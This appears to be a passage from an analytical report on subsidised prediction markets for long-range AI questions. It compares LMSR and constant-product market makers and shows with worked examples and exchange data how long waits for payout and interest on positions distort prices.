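A sponsor minimises its expected payment by starting the price at its own belief, as Hanson points out. Suppose the foundation thinks the chance is 10%, and traders will eventually become certain of the outcome. If the price starts at 50%, the foundation pays $10,000 whatever the outcome. If it starts at 10%, with the same b, the foundation pays $33,219 with a probability of 10% and $1,520 with a probability of 90%, which averages $4,690. This average is b times the entropy of the starting price, a measure of how uncertain that probability is. With a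 starting price of 50%, the other $5,310 would go, on average, to the first person to move the price to 10%, for information the foundation already had.

A sponsor with a firm opinion has to choose between a low average cost and a low worst-case loss. A foundation with a fixed grant can't pay out $33,219, so it would have to accept the smaller b.

The foundation could use the same formula to run a single market over dates, with ten one-year periods and an eleventh answer for "later or never". With a maximum loss of $10,000 and equal starting prices, b is 10,000/ln 11, or about 4,170. Ten separate Yes/No markets with that b, one for each deadline, could lose nearly $29,000. In the single market, the price for any deadline is the sum of the prices of the periods before it, so a later deadline always costs at least as much as an earlier one. This prevents the inconsistency in Kalshi's prices,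 where "before July 2028" cost less than "before April 2028".

### Choosing b

Because the loss limit is b ln 2, choosing b for a market that starts at 50% is the same as choosing the budget. The table shows what different budgets mean for a trader who moves the price from 50% to his belief:

| Largest loss | b | Stake to reach 60% | Expected profit at 60% | Stake to reach 20% | Expected profit at 20% |
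|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,443 | $322 | $29 | $1,322 | $278 |
| $10,000 | 14,427 | $3,219 | $290 | $13,219 | $2,781 |
| $100,000 | 144,270 | $32,193 | $2,905 | $132,193 | $27,807 |

When b is small, even modest trades move the price a lot. Anyone with $322 can move the $1,000 market ten points from 50%, even without doing any research. Other forecasters have little reason to correct the price, because one who is sure it should be 50% would expect to earn about $29 by moving it back.

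If b is large, the price may hardly move. An expert who correctly believes the chance is 20% needs over $130,000 to move the price in the $100,000 market to that level. Most people who know a lot about AI do not have that much to put into one bet, and those who do may not want to.

Caution makes this worse. Suppose Ben has logarithmic utility, like the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, and owns $10,000. In the $10,000 market he would spend about $4,300 and stop when the price reached 37%, although he believes the probability is 20%. If he owned $100,000, he would push the price down to 23%. He would also reach 23% with his original $10,000 if the foundation cut the subsidy to $1,000, because only the ratio of his wealth to b matters. A smaller subsidy therefore lets the price get closer to the opinion of whoever traded last, but gives that person less reason to form an opinion.

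The expected profit is also roughly proportional to the square of the disagreement. In the $10,000 market, a trader who believes 52% when the price is 50% would stake $589 for an expected profit of $12. A ten-point disagreement has an expected profit of $290, enough to pay for about three hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and a thirty-point disagreement would pay for almost 28 hours. The foundation should therefore expect its $10,000 to correct large errors but not small ones. If it expects to attract several serious forecasters with a few thousand dollars each, a b of about 14,000 is reasonable, since together they can move the price a long way. With only one or two, most of the budget will probably go unused.

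*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which an LMSR automated market maker was more accurate than an order book. The advantage was greatest on questions with little activity. That is encouraging for AI contracts, which also have little activity, but the researchers could only score questions that had resolved.

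### Constant-product makers

The main alternative to the LMSR is the constant-product maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the number of Yes shares times the number of No shares constant. Manifold uses a variant of it.

Suppose the foundation puts in $10,000, which buys 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares. The product of the two numbers is 100 million. Ben pays $10,000 for No shares. The program turns his money into another 10,000 pairs, so the pool briefly has 20,000 of each. It then gives Ben No shares until the product is back at 100 million, which leaves 20,000 Yes and 5,000 No in the pool and 15,000 No shares with Ben. The Yes price is the number of No shares in the pool divided by the pool's total, so it is now 5,000/25,000, or 20%. Ben expects a payout of $12,000 and a profit of $2,000.

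The foundation's largest loss is $10,000 in both designs, but Ben made $2,781 from the LMSR for the same correction. The constant-product maker keeps more of the subsidy for later. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, give formulas for what the pool is worth if the current price is the right probability. The LMSR pool is worth b times the entropy of the price, and the constant-product pool is worth 2L√(p(1 − p)), where L is 10,000 in this example. This value is also what the sponsor can still expect to pay traders if the price eventually reaches 0 or 1:

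| Current price | Left in the LMSR pool | Left in the constant-product pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $7,219 | $8,000 |
| 5% | $2,864 | $4,359 |
| 1% | $808 | $1,990 |

At a price of 1%, the constant-product maker has more than twice as much of its subsidy left as the LMSR. It is therefore the better choice if the foundation mostly cares about telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk, as it might with a question about an AI catastrophe. The LMSR is better if the important errors are in the middle of the price range. At 50 cents, it takes about 577 shares to move the LMSR's price by one cent, against 400 for the constant-product maker, so the LMSR can absorb more trading and pays more for a given correction.

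### Paying traders to react to news

When news arrives, an automated market maker's price stays wrong until somebody trades, and the first traders profit at the pool's expense. Moallemi and colleagues study this cost, which economists call loss-versus-rebalancing. The name comes from comparing the pool with an imaginary portfolio that makes the same trades at the new, correct price.

Suppose news raises the right probability from 20% to 25%. A trader who buys Yes from the foundation's LMSR until the price is 25 cents expects to make $107. A five-point move from 5% to 10% is worth $298, and one from 50% to 55% is worth $72. In general, the foundation's expected loss from a small price change is half the square of the change, times the curvature of the pool's value at the current price. For the LMSR, the curvature is b/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%.

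This loss is the sponsor's subsidy, because traders earn it by correcting the price. If the price moves gradually and ends at 0 or 1, the expected losses over the life of the market add up to the pool's starting value. The foundation's choice of formula affects which corrections earn the money and when, but the expected total is still $10,000.

Moallemi and colleagues then look for a formula that makes the rate of loss per dollar in the pool the same at every price. The formula for this "uniform" maker depends on how the price is likely to move. If evidence arrives as a stream of small independent clues, the constant-product maker is uniform. If the outcome depends on whether a running score finishes above a line, as with the vote margin in an election, a different formula is needed, because the constant-product maker's rate of loss per dollar grows without limit as the price approaches 0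 or 1.

A uniform loss is most useful when many people fund the pool. If losses per dollar were higher at some prices, well-informed funders would withdraw their money whenever the price reached those levels, and the pool would shrink when it was most needed. A foundation that pays the whole subsidy itself doesn't have this problem. Moallemi and colleagues accept that it may even prefer an uneven loss, because it might value accuracy more at around 50%, where a decision is most likely to depend on the forecast.

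The model also assumes that prices move continuously, but AI news often makes them jump. Suppose the foundation's market is at 50% when a company demonstrates a system that almost certainly meets the criteria, and the right price becomes 95%. The first traders to react expect to make $7,136 from the LMSR, over 70% of the foundation's budget, for reading the announcement a few minutes before everyone else. The LMSR would pay the same to traders who moved the price that far after months of research. If the date of an announcement is known, the sponsor can take some money out of the pool beforehand, but AI developers do not always give notice.

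### Spreading the subsidy over time

A sponsor can control when it spends the subsidy by changing the maker's liquidity over time. In their running-score example, Moallemi and colleagues assume that prices become more volatile as the deadline approaches, because new information has less time to be reversed. If the sponsor keeps a uniform maker's liquidity fixed, the average share of the subsidy remaining is the square root of the share of time remaining. In a ten-year market, an average of 71% would remain after five years and 32% after nine. Almost a third of the money would therefore go to traders in the final year, when the foundation has probably already made the decisions the forecast was meant to inform.

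Moallemi and colleagues derive the liquidity needed to produce any planned pattern of losses, and work through two examples in which the sponsor expects to lose a quarter of its capital. To lose $10,000, the foundation would have to set aside $40,000. Under an even schedule, half of this goes into the pool at the start and the rest stays in cash, and the expected loss is the same every year. Under a front-loaded schedule, all $40,000 goes in at once, and the foundation then takes money out quickly. For a ten-year market the figures are:

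| Years passed | Even: liquidity compared with the start | Even: expected loss so far | Front-loaded: liquidity compared with the start | Front-loaded: expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| 3 | 84% | $3,000 | 50% | $4,615 |
| 5 | 71% | $5,000 | 31% | $6,667 |
| 9 | 32% | $9,000 | 9% | $9,474 |

Front-loading the subsidy looks sensible for most AI questions, because an early forecast gives a foundation more time to act on it. But the price becomes easier to move later, when the pool is small.

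These schedules need a known resolution date, because the formula for liquidity contains the time remaining. A question like "When will AI reach the milestone?" has no such date. Even the foundation's ten-year question has only a latest possible date, since the market ends early if the answer is Yes. If the milestone is reached in year three, the even schedule will have allowed for only $3,000 of losses, and much of the pool will go to whoever reacts first.

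The foundation could avoid part of this problem by running a series of one-year contracts, each with its own small subsidy and a fixed end date, but this would not give it a ten-year forecast at the start. It could also reduce b by a fixed percentage each year, which needs no end date but no longer guarantees that spending will follow a plan.

The model also assumes an interest rate of zero. That is harmless for a market on a football match, but over ten years it leaves out the main reason traders stay away, which is the interest they could earn elsewhere.

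### SciCast, an earlier subsidised market

The largest test of the LMSR on questions about technology was SciCast, which George Mason University ran from November 2013 until 2015 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It followed DAGGRE, a smaller market on world events. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013) planned for about 1,000 SciCast questions at a time, compared with roughly 100 on DAGGRE.

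SciCast's users mostly played for points, and they changed probabilities directly instead of buying shares. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. A user who changed a probability gained or lost b ln(new probability/old probability) points, depending on the outcome, so users saw the scoring rule directly.

Users could also forecast the chance of A if B happens, and the program cancelled the bet if B didn't happen. Hanson had proved that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only one under which such a bet leaves the probability of B unchanged. An expert on robot hands could therefore forecast whether an AI will assemble a model kit, given that it passes a Turing test, without changing the forecast for the Turing test.

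Adding these combinations doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum cost. Suppose the foundation wants forecasts for four separate tests. Four LMSR markets starting at 50% can lose up to 4b ln 2 in total. One market over all sixteen combinations of passes and failures can lose up to b ln 16, which is the same amount. With $10,000, b would be about 3,607 either way. The computation is harder, though, because the number of combinations doubles with every question. SciCast stored only the links between questions that users had added, and it charged more for links that took more computation.

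The program also freed money that users couldn't lose. Laskey and colleagues give the example of someone who pays $7 for a claim worth $10 if A happens, and later $3 for a claim worth $10 if it doesn't. Together the claims are certain to pay $10, but a simple market would hold that $10 until A was settled. SciCast calculated the least each user could end up with across all outcomes and let them spend that amount. This matters far more for questions that take years to resolve than for those that take days.

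By early 2015 SciCast had over 10,000 users, around 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, according to *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015). Each question averaged one forecast every four days, so an order book would have been empty most of the time.

According to the same slides, small payments for taking part produced large spikes in activity, while badges and thank-you notes did little. The organisers then offered prizes for accuracy between November 2014 and March 2015. The top 15 participants would each get $2,250 to spend at Amazon and the next 135 would each get $225, for a total of $64,125, or about $80 per question.

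*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy 2018) reports an average error of 0.3 over 619 completed questions, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. With the prizes, the error was 0.1. Twardy, who led the project, does not define the error. It may be the version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for Yes and No, which also gives a coin toss 0.5. If so, 0.3 equals 0.15 on the scale used earlier for election forecasts. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testing found SciCast beat existing accuracy benchmarks "by up to 40%", which is the best case, not the average.

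The fall from 0.3 to 0.1 suggests that paying for accuracy helps a lot, but the organisers did not randomly choose which questions had prizes, and questions in the prize period may have been easier or closer to their end dates. Prizes for the top 150 also encourage gambling, since someone ranked 200th has nothing to lose from an extreme forecast. A subsidised LMSR with real money does not create this incentive.

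All of SciCast's completed questions resolved within about two years, so we can't use them to judge how well the LMSR works over ten. Another problem is that the wording of one of its longer questions varied. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) described it as whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017, and put the chance at just over 50%. The project's own slides worded it as whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone, which a single free trial could satisfy. The difference didn't matter to its forecasters, because IARPA's funding ran out in 2015 and the market closed more than two years before the deadline.

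## How waiting for the payout distorts the price

Ben, who gives the milestone a 20% chance, staked $13,219 to move the foundation's price from 50 cents to 20. His expected profit came to only about 1.9% a year over ten years. A bond at 4% would turn the same stake into about $19,700 over that time, with hardly any risk. If he compares the two, he will stop buying long before the price falls to 20 cents.

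### The no-trade band

A dollar that arrives at resolution is worth D = exp(−rT) today. A trader who puts the chance of Yes at q expects a Yes share to pay q dollars at resolution, which is worth qD now, so she gains by buying Yes only if it costs less than qD. A No share is worth (1 − q)D to her and costs $1 minus the price of Yes, so she gains by buying No only if Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − q)D.

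The prices between these two limits are the trader's no-trade band. At 4% over ten years, D is about 0.67, so Ben's limits are 0.2 × 0.67, or 13 cents, and 1 − 0.8 × 0.67, or 46 cents. At 45 cents, he thinks the price is 25 cents too high but still prefers the bond. The band is 1 − D wide whatever the trader believes, which is 33 cents here.

Waiting also makes it harder for two people to bet against each other. Ada will pay at most D times her probability of Yes for a Yes share, and Ben at most D times his probability of No for a No share. Together they have to put up $1. They can do so only if Ada's probability of Yes exceeds Ben's by at least 1/D − 1. At 4% interest the figures are:

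| Years to resolution | D | Band for someone who believes 20% | Disagreement needed for two people to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 19¢ to 23¢ | 4 points |
| 2 | 0.92 | 18¢ to 26¢ | 8 points |
| 5 | 0.82 | 16¢ to 35¢ | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.67 | 13¢ to 46¢ | 49 points |

Once D falls below one half, no disagreement is large enough to make two traders bet against each other, even if one is certain of Yes and the other is certain of No. At 4% a year, this happens when resolution is about 17 years away. For traders who expect 10% a year from the stock market, it happens at about seven years.

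These limits assume that traders hold their shares to the end. Ben could sell early if other people came to agree with him, but the buyer would still have to wait for the payout and would pay less because of it.

On a question with a deadline, the two sides also wait for different lengths of time. If AI reaches the milestone in year four, Yes holders collect then, whereas No holders can never collect before the end of year ten. Suppose Ben thinks that the milestone, if it comes, is equally likely to come at any point in the decade. The average discount factor on a Yes payout is then 0.82 instead of 0.67, so he would buy Yes below 16 cents instead of 13. He would still buy No only when the price of Yes is above 46 cents. Delay therefore discourages No buyers more than Yes buyers, and the price of Yes is more likely to be too high than too low.

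### A bigger subsidy doesn't move the price further

In the foundation's LMSR market, which starts at 50 cents, Ben buys No shares until Yes costs 46 cents and then stops. The parameter b determines how many shares he buys on the way, but it doesn't appear in his limit:

| Foundation's largest loss | Ben stops at | No shares bought | Stake | Expected profit in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
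| $1,000 | 46¢ | 210 | $109 | $4 |
| $10,000 | 46¢ | 2,096 | $1,086 | $38 |
| $100,000 | 46¢ | 20,959 | $10,860 | $380 |

Without the wait, the $10,000 market offered Ben $2,781 for the same opinion. To offer him that much in today's money, the foundation would have to risk more than $700,000, and the price would still stop at 46 cents. The extra money would make the price harder for others to move and might pay for Ben to do more research, but the foundation still couldn't tell from the price what he had concluded.

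Most people would not trade at all. At a starting price of 50 cents, only people who put the chance above 75% gain by buying Yes, and only those who put it below 25% gain by buying No. If Ada, who puts the chance at 70%, arrives after Ben, who puts it at 20%, she buys Yes until it costs 47 cents. Their estimates differ by 50 points, but they would stop trading at prices within half a cent of each other.

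The foundation's starting price therefore has a lot of influence. If the foundation starts the market at its own estimate of 20 cents, a No share costs 80 cents but is worth at most 67 cents to a trader who wants 4% a year, even one certain of No. Such traders won't push the price down, and they will push it up only if they believe the chance of Yes is above about 30%, or nearer 24% with early payment for Yes. A price that stays at 20 cents for years may look like agreement with the foundation when traders just can't trade profitably.

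Ben's limit falls as the deadline approaches. If he never changes his mind, he will buy more No shares with five years left, until Yes costs about 35 cents, and again with one year left, until it costs 23 cents. Someone watching the price halve over nine years might conclude that the outlook for AI had worsened, even without any news. The price would also reflect most of Ben's opinion only in the last few years, when it is least useful to the foundation.

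### Why prices drift towards 50 cents

With many traders, the price depends on how many people on each side stay out of the market. Two models predict that long waits push prices towards 50 cents.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) starts from the money each side puts at risk. At a price of 20 cents, a Yes buyer ties up 20 cents and a No buyer ties up 80. Suppose one trader thinks the chance is 22% and another thinks it is 18%. Both expect to gain 2 cents a share, but that is a 10% return for the Yes buyer and only 2.5% for the No buyer. If both could earn 8% elsewhere during the wait, only the Yes buyer trades, and the price rises. At 80 cents, No costs less, so the price falls. Maresca extended this model to a two-year contract on an event with a 5% chance and got a price of about 11 cents, though the AI traders in Maresca's own simulated markets produced a distortion of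 less than one point.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, look instead at which traders drop out. If a Yes contract costs 80 cents and resolves in two years, then at 4% annual interest only people who put the probability above 87% expect to gain by buying Yes, and only people who put it below 78% expect to gain by buying No. Everyone in between stays out. That range extends 7 points above the price but only 2 points below it, so more potential Yes buyers drop out.

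Losing a wider range of Yes buyers than No buyers would not by itself move the price. At 80 cents, a dollar buys four times as many No shares as Yes shares, so each missing No buyer has a larger effect. In Page and Clemen's model the two effects cancel, and the price moves only if opinions are denser on one side of it, as they usually are. When traders stake their whole budgets, as in Manski's model, the price already lies between the typical opinion and 50 cents. Most traders' beliefs are then slightly farther from 50 than the price is, within the range that the wait excludes. When those traders leave, the price moves closer to 50.

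Both models use the same condition for trading, since the return beats the bond exactly when the price is below qD. Page and Clemen also ran simulations with 10,000 traders, some risk-neutral and some with logarithmic utility. Waiting pulled prices towards the middle in every case, most strongly near 0 and 100.

### What past prices show

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on Intrade, a betting exchange that has since closed. Their data covered 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets, which lasted 205 days on average and 649 at most. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

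Those figures pool trades regardless of how long before the outcome they were made. Page and Clemen also compared prices more than 100 days before expiry with later ones, but only in charts, which show a stronger pull towards 50 cents for the earlier prices. Maresca gives the bias beyond 100 days as 4.7 to 10.9 points, but that range does not appear in Page and Clemen's article, so the pooled gaps of 4.7 and 7.4 points, or 9.1 and 12.8 for politics, are a safer guide. Page and Clemen's fitted curve also cannot be extended to an AI question. Maresca tried it on a two-year contract and got implausible errors of more than 30 points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%.

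Page and Clemen tested whether traders could have profited from the error by applying a simple rule to the later half of their markets, buying above 50 cents and selling below. The average return was 9.55%, but the profit vanished for a trader who discounts the future at 25% a year. A rule fitted more closely to the earlier data lost its profit at a discount rate of 15%. These rates are high, but good traders may well have them, because locking money into one long contract means giving up a series of short bets. Someone who earns 2% on each short bet, for example, makes over 10% from five in a row. The traders whose judgement the foundation most wants may therefore be the least willing to wait.

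Page and Clemen's model does not explain trading at extreme prices. If everyone discounts at the same rate, nobody should ever buy a share for more than D, yet Intrade users traded contracts above 95 cents and below 5 cents more than a year before expiry. Page and Clemen suspect that the traders who remain at those prices are gamblers, or people who want the public to see a particular price. Questions about AI risk could easily attract the latter.

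Long-running markets are not always more biased. Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding, in *The Temporal Evolution of Mispricing in Prediction Markets*, studied 3,363 political markets on the exchange PredictIt from 2014 to 2016. Markets that lasted more than 50 days had the smallest average bias, too small to distinguish from zero, although on the last day they had the largest. They attribute the low bias to long-running markets' tendency to concern important events, which draw more money, and the last-day bias to the crowd that media coverage brings in at the end. Their charts cover only the final 50 days of trading, so this is evidence about popularity more than about long waits. The finding still matters for the foundation because its question has a long wait but lacks that popularity.

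Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le's measure is a slope. At a slope of 1, prices match frequencies, and above 1 they are too close to 50 cents. To correct a price, one raises its odds to the power of the slope (this leaves out a second, smaller correction for a general tilt towards Yes or No). A price of 20 cents has odds of 0.25. With a slope of 1.73 these become 0.091, which is a probability of about 8%. The slopes for Kalshi are:

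| Subject | Slope in the last hour | Slope more than a month ahead | Chance implied by 20¢ more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 21% |

Every slope is higher for the early prices, as one would expect if waiting pulls prices towards 50 cents. But waiting can't explain the differences between subjects. Political prices are too close to 50 cents even in the last hour, when the wait is almost over, and entertainment prices are about right more than a month ahead. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise.

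None of the rows is about AI. Le groups Polymarket contracts on technology launches with celebrity events and memes in a large "other" category. A 20-cent price means a probability of 8% or 21%, depending on which subject AI resembles. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe separated technology in their Polymarket data, but their results for it depended on how they weighted the purchases.

They also tested the waiting explanation more directly. In some Polymarket events, traders can share collateral between rival outcomes, so betting against a long shot ties up less cash. If tied-up cash made long shots too expensive, people who bought long shots should lose less in those events, but they did not. This is evidence against waiting as the main cause of the bias in general. However, the data cover only trades from November 2022 to March 2026, so none involved a wait of more than three and a half years.

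### Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?

The effect of waiting is easiest to see in a contract whose outcome nobody seriously doubts. Early in 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Traders staked over $100,000 in three days, and the price of Yes peaked at 5 cents before settling at about 3.

Neyman (2025), in the LessWrong post *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year?*, asked why nobody pushed the price down. A trader who took all the Yes offers down to 1 cent could earn about $13,000, but would have to lock up over $1 million until the end of the year. Treasury bonds would have paid much more on the same money.

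It is harder to explain why anybody bought Yes. Some buyers may have been believers or jokers, and some may have hoped for a mistaken resolution, but Neyman doubted that these motives explained purchases of hundreds of dollars at a time. His friend Jesse Richardson, who traded on the site, suggested that the buyers were betting that No holders would want their money back later in the year to use in more exciting markets.

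Neyman gives an example in the comments on the post. A trader has paid 97 cents for a No share on the Jesus market. In November she sees a candidate for mayor of New York trading at 70 cents and thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. She would sell her No share for 95 cents to buy that contract, because she expects to make over 20% on it. Selling No at 95 cents is the same as paying 5 cents for Yes, so somebody who bought Yes at 3 cents can now sell at 5, even though neither of them thinks that Jesus is about to return.

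In late October 2024, Yes shares on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, traded at about 0.3 cents. On election day the price rose to about 1.5 cents because No holders were selling their shares to get cash for other election bets. People who had bought Yes at the lower price made five times their money, although Harris's chance of winning the state had not improved.

The theory is probably partly right. A commenter quoted a well-known trader who knew the largest Yes holders as saying that it explained some of their buying, and that Polymarket's rewards for posting offers explained the rest. Traders put about $3.3 million into the market over the year, and Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) gave the No side's annual return as 5.5%.

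The 2026 version of the market showed how easily a small group can move such a price. In February somebody opened a second contract on whether the price of the first would be above 5 cents during a particular hour. Yes on the first contract had been trading at about 2.5 cents. According to InGame, people then began buying it, and it reached 4.7 cents before the second contract settled at zero, with over $665,000 traded. Polymarket advertised the rise on social media. A similar jump in a contract on an AI catastrophe would look like alarming news and be just as expensive to correct.

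The distortion would be much larger over ten years. If every trader wanted a return of 4% a year, a ten-year contract on an event everyone knew was impossible could stay at any price up to 33 cents.

### Reading the discount from near-certain contracts

Neyman pointed out that the price of a contract titled "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025" would depend only on how much traders want cash. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, used this idea to estimate the discount factor, D, from real contracts. They assume that a contract's price is its probability multiplied by D, so when the probability is almost 1, the price is almost D. The No share in the Jesus market traded at about 96 cents for months, which implies a return of about 4.2% if held to resolution.

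Gebele and Matthes collected Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven days and had not later collapsed. Some of these were below $1 because people had real doubts about the outcome. To reduce the effect of doubt, they looked only at the highest prices for each length of wait, where doubt should be smallest. The annual rate these prices imply depends on how strictly one defines "highest", and three definitions gave averages of 3.06%, 4.36% and 6.89%.

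They then tested whether the discount explains why long-dated prices look wrong. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between price and outcome widened by about 6 percentage points for each year of remaining wait. Dividing each price by D reduced this widening by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the rate. The results were similar when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to another.

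The 88% figure is the least secure because it comes from the highest rate, which includes more contracts whose outcomes were in real doubt, and any such doubt is counted as interest. The correction also made little difference to overall accuracy. For contracts more than 180 days from resolution, the Brier score improved from 0.1070 to 0.1063, since most of a forecast's error comes from not knowing what will happen.

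These rates are a poor guide to an AI question at 40%, mainly because the formula can't hold for both sides of a contract. At a D of 0.67, a 40% chance would make Yes worth 27 cents and No worth 40 cents, a total of 67 cents. The exchange requires the two prices to add up to $1, so together they must exceed the formula's values by 33 cents. A commenter on Neyman's post made the same complaint about the Jesus market, that a pair of shares paying $1 in a year should cost less than $1 today.

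In a near-certain contract, the expensive side sells at its discounted value, and a few gamblers or speculators on the cheap side pay the extra. At 40%, buyers of either side might be overpaying. Dividing the Yes price by D is right only if Yes sells at its discounted value. If No does, the Yes price should be corrected down instead of up.

Somebody who buys No on the Jesus market is in effect buying a bond, and will accept roughly a bond's return. Somebody who buys an AI contract at 40% can lose their whole stake, so they may want a higher return. They may also worry about whether the exchange will survive and how a judge will interpret the rules. Gebele and Matthes's charts cover waits of up to about a year, and nobody has measured the return traders want for waiting a decade.

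### Correcting one AI price

In April 2026 Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2029 stood at 44 cents, with about 3.7 years to go. The table shows which beliefs would give a trader no reason to buy either side at that price. The lowest is 1 − 0.56/D and the highest is 0.44/D. The first three rates are Gebele and Matthes's, and 10% is a rough long-run return on shares:

| Yearly return wanted | D | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
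|---|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 0.89 | 37% | 49% |
| 4.36% | 0.85 | 34% | 52% |
| 6.89% | 0.78 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 20% | 63% |

The top of each range is too high if Yes holders get paid as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement. If the announcement is equally likely at any point before the deadline, the tops fall to 46%, 48%, 50% and 52%. The bottoms don't change, because No holders still wait until the end. So the price is stronger evidence against a probability of 60% than against one of 30%.

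Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which narrows all these ranges. The gap between the best buy and sell offers widens them again by a few cents.

Le's slopes would give a much smaller correction, turning a price of 44 cents into a probability between 40% and 44%, depending on the subject. This doesn't contradict the larger correction, because Le's figures are averages over many contracts, and near 50 cents the errors in the two directions mostly cancel. A reader interpreting a single AI contract can't rely on that cancellation. If the foundation's own ten-year market stood at 44 cents, and its traders wanted a return of 4% a year, anyone who put the chance of the milestone between 16% and 53% would have no reason to trade.

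## Interest, loans and rewards for posting quotes

Ben stops buying No shares once Yes falls to 46 cents, because his money would earn 4% a year in a bond and earns nothing in the contract. An exchange or a sponsor can reduce that gap in returns by paying him interest, lending him the stake, locking up less of it, or keeping it invested while he waits.

### Interest on positions

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as cash on 10 October 2024, at 4.05% a year. By December 2026 the rate was 3.50%. Positions in every market earn interest, including those in AI contracts. Only customers in the United States are eligible, and they must keep an average of $250 in the account. At midnight each day, Kalshi values the account at the last traded prices and adds a day's interest.

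Suppose Kalshi hosted the foundation's ten-year question, and Ben could buy No shares for 74 cents. If the price stayed there, ten years of interest at 3.5% would add about 30 cents a share. Ben expects a payout of 80 cents, so he would end up with $1.10 on average, exactly what 74 cents would grow to in a bond at 4%. He would therefore keep buying until Yes cost 26 cents, instead of stopping at 46. His no-trade band shrinks on the other side too, but how much depends on what he could earn elsewhere:

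| Return available elsewhere | Ben's band without interest | Ben's band with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13¢ to 46¢ | 18¢ to 26¢ |
| 7% | 10¢ to 60¢ | 12¢ to 50¢ |
| 10% | 7¢ to 71¢ | 9¢ to 65¢ |

Interest at the bond rate attracts people who would otherwise hold bonds, but does little to attract those who would otherwise hold shares or make a series of short-term bets.

The interest also depends on the market price. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25. She then earns interest on $250, although she paid $500. A trader who disagrees with the crowd and is proved right only in year nine would earn the least interest during the years when the crowd was most wrong. Traders also cannot lock in the rate. Kalshi may change it at any time, and it was down to 3.25% in early 2026.

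Polymarket pays 4% a year on selected long-dated markets, out of its own treasury. In March 2026 its list had thirteen events, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI. Once an hour, at a random moment, the exchange values each trader's shares in these markets at the latest mid-prices. A trader with 30,000 Yes shares at 53 cents and 10,000 No shares at 45 cents holds a position worth $20,400, which earns about 9 cents an hour.

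Traders can collect this reward without making a forecast. Someone who holds 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares in the same market is certain to receive $10,000, and earns nearly $400 a year in the meantime. Gebele and Matthes warn that this could backfire, because traders who can get a safe 4% on the same exchange may demand a higher return before locking money into a contract that pays no reward. No AI contract paid the reward in March. They do not yet see this effect clearly in the data.

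Kalshi also has an offer that competes with its own long contracts. It pays 7% on money behind perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price with no end date, provided the trader holds at least one position from a list that includes Bitcoin and gold. The offer ends once Kalshi has paid out $7 million.

A third firm, Interactive Brokers, is a general brokerage that also sells event contracts. According to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, it pays interest on the current value of each position at the US central bank's benchmark rate minus half a percentage point. The post estimates that a trader holding a position for ten years would still need an edge of about 20% over traditional investments. Half a point a year compounds to only about 5% over that period, so the estimate must assume an alternative that returns nearly two points a year more than the interest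 on the contract.

Gebele and Matthes looked for the effect of interest by comparing the highest prices of near-certain contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi's prices stayed closer to $1 and varied less with the time remaining, as one would expect if interest compensates traders for waiting. But the exchanges also differ in their users, fees, liquidity and rules for settling disputes, and the researchers call the comparison only suggestive.

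Interest need not cost the foundation much. If it ran its own market, it could hold the collateral in Treasury bills and pass the income on to traders. Gebele and Matthes suggest a similar arrangement on a blockchain, using a collateral token that earns a yield. Polymarket chooses which events qualify for interest, so the foundation would have to persuade it to include an AI contract.

### A simulated test of interest

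Nobody can yet measure how interest affects the accuracy of real long-dated prices, because too few long contracts have run from start to finish since the exchanges introduced interest. Maresca instead simulated 400 markets, in each of which ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 traded a single Yes/No contract, starting with $10,000 each. Maresca instructed five copies to have a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one, and left out cautious copies because they had hardly traded in trial runs.

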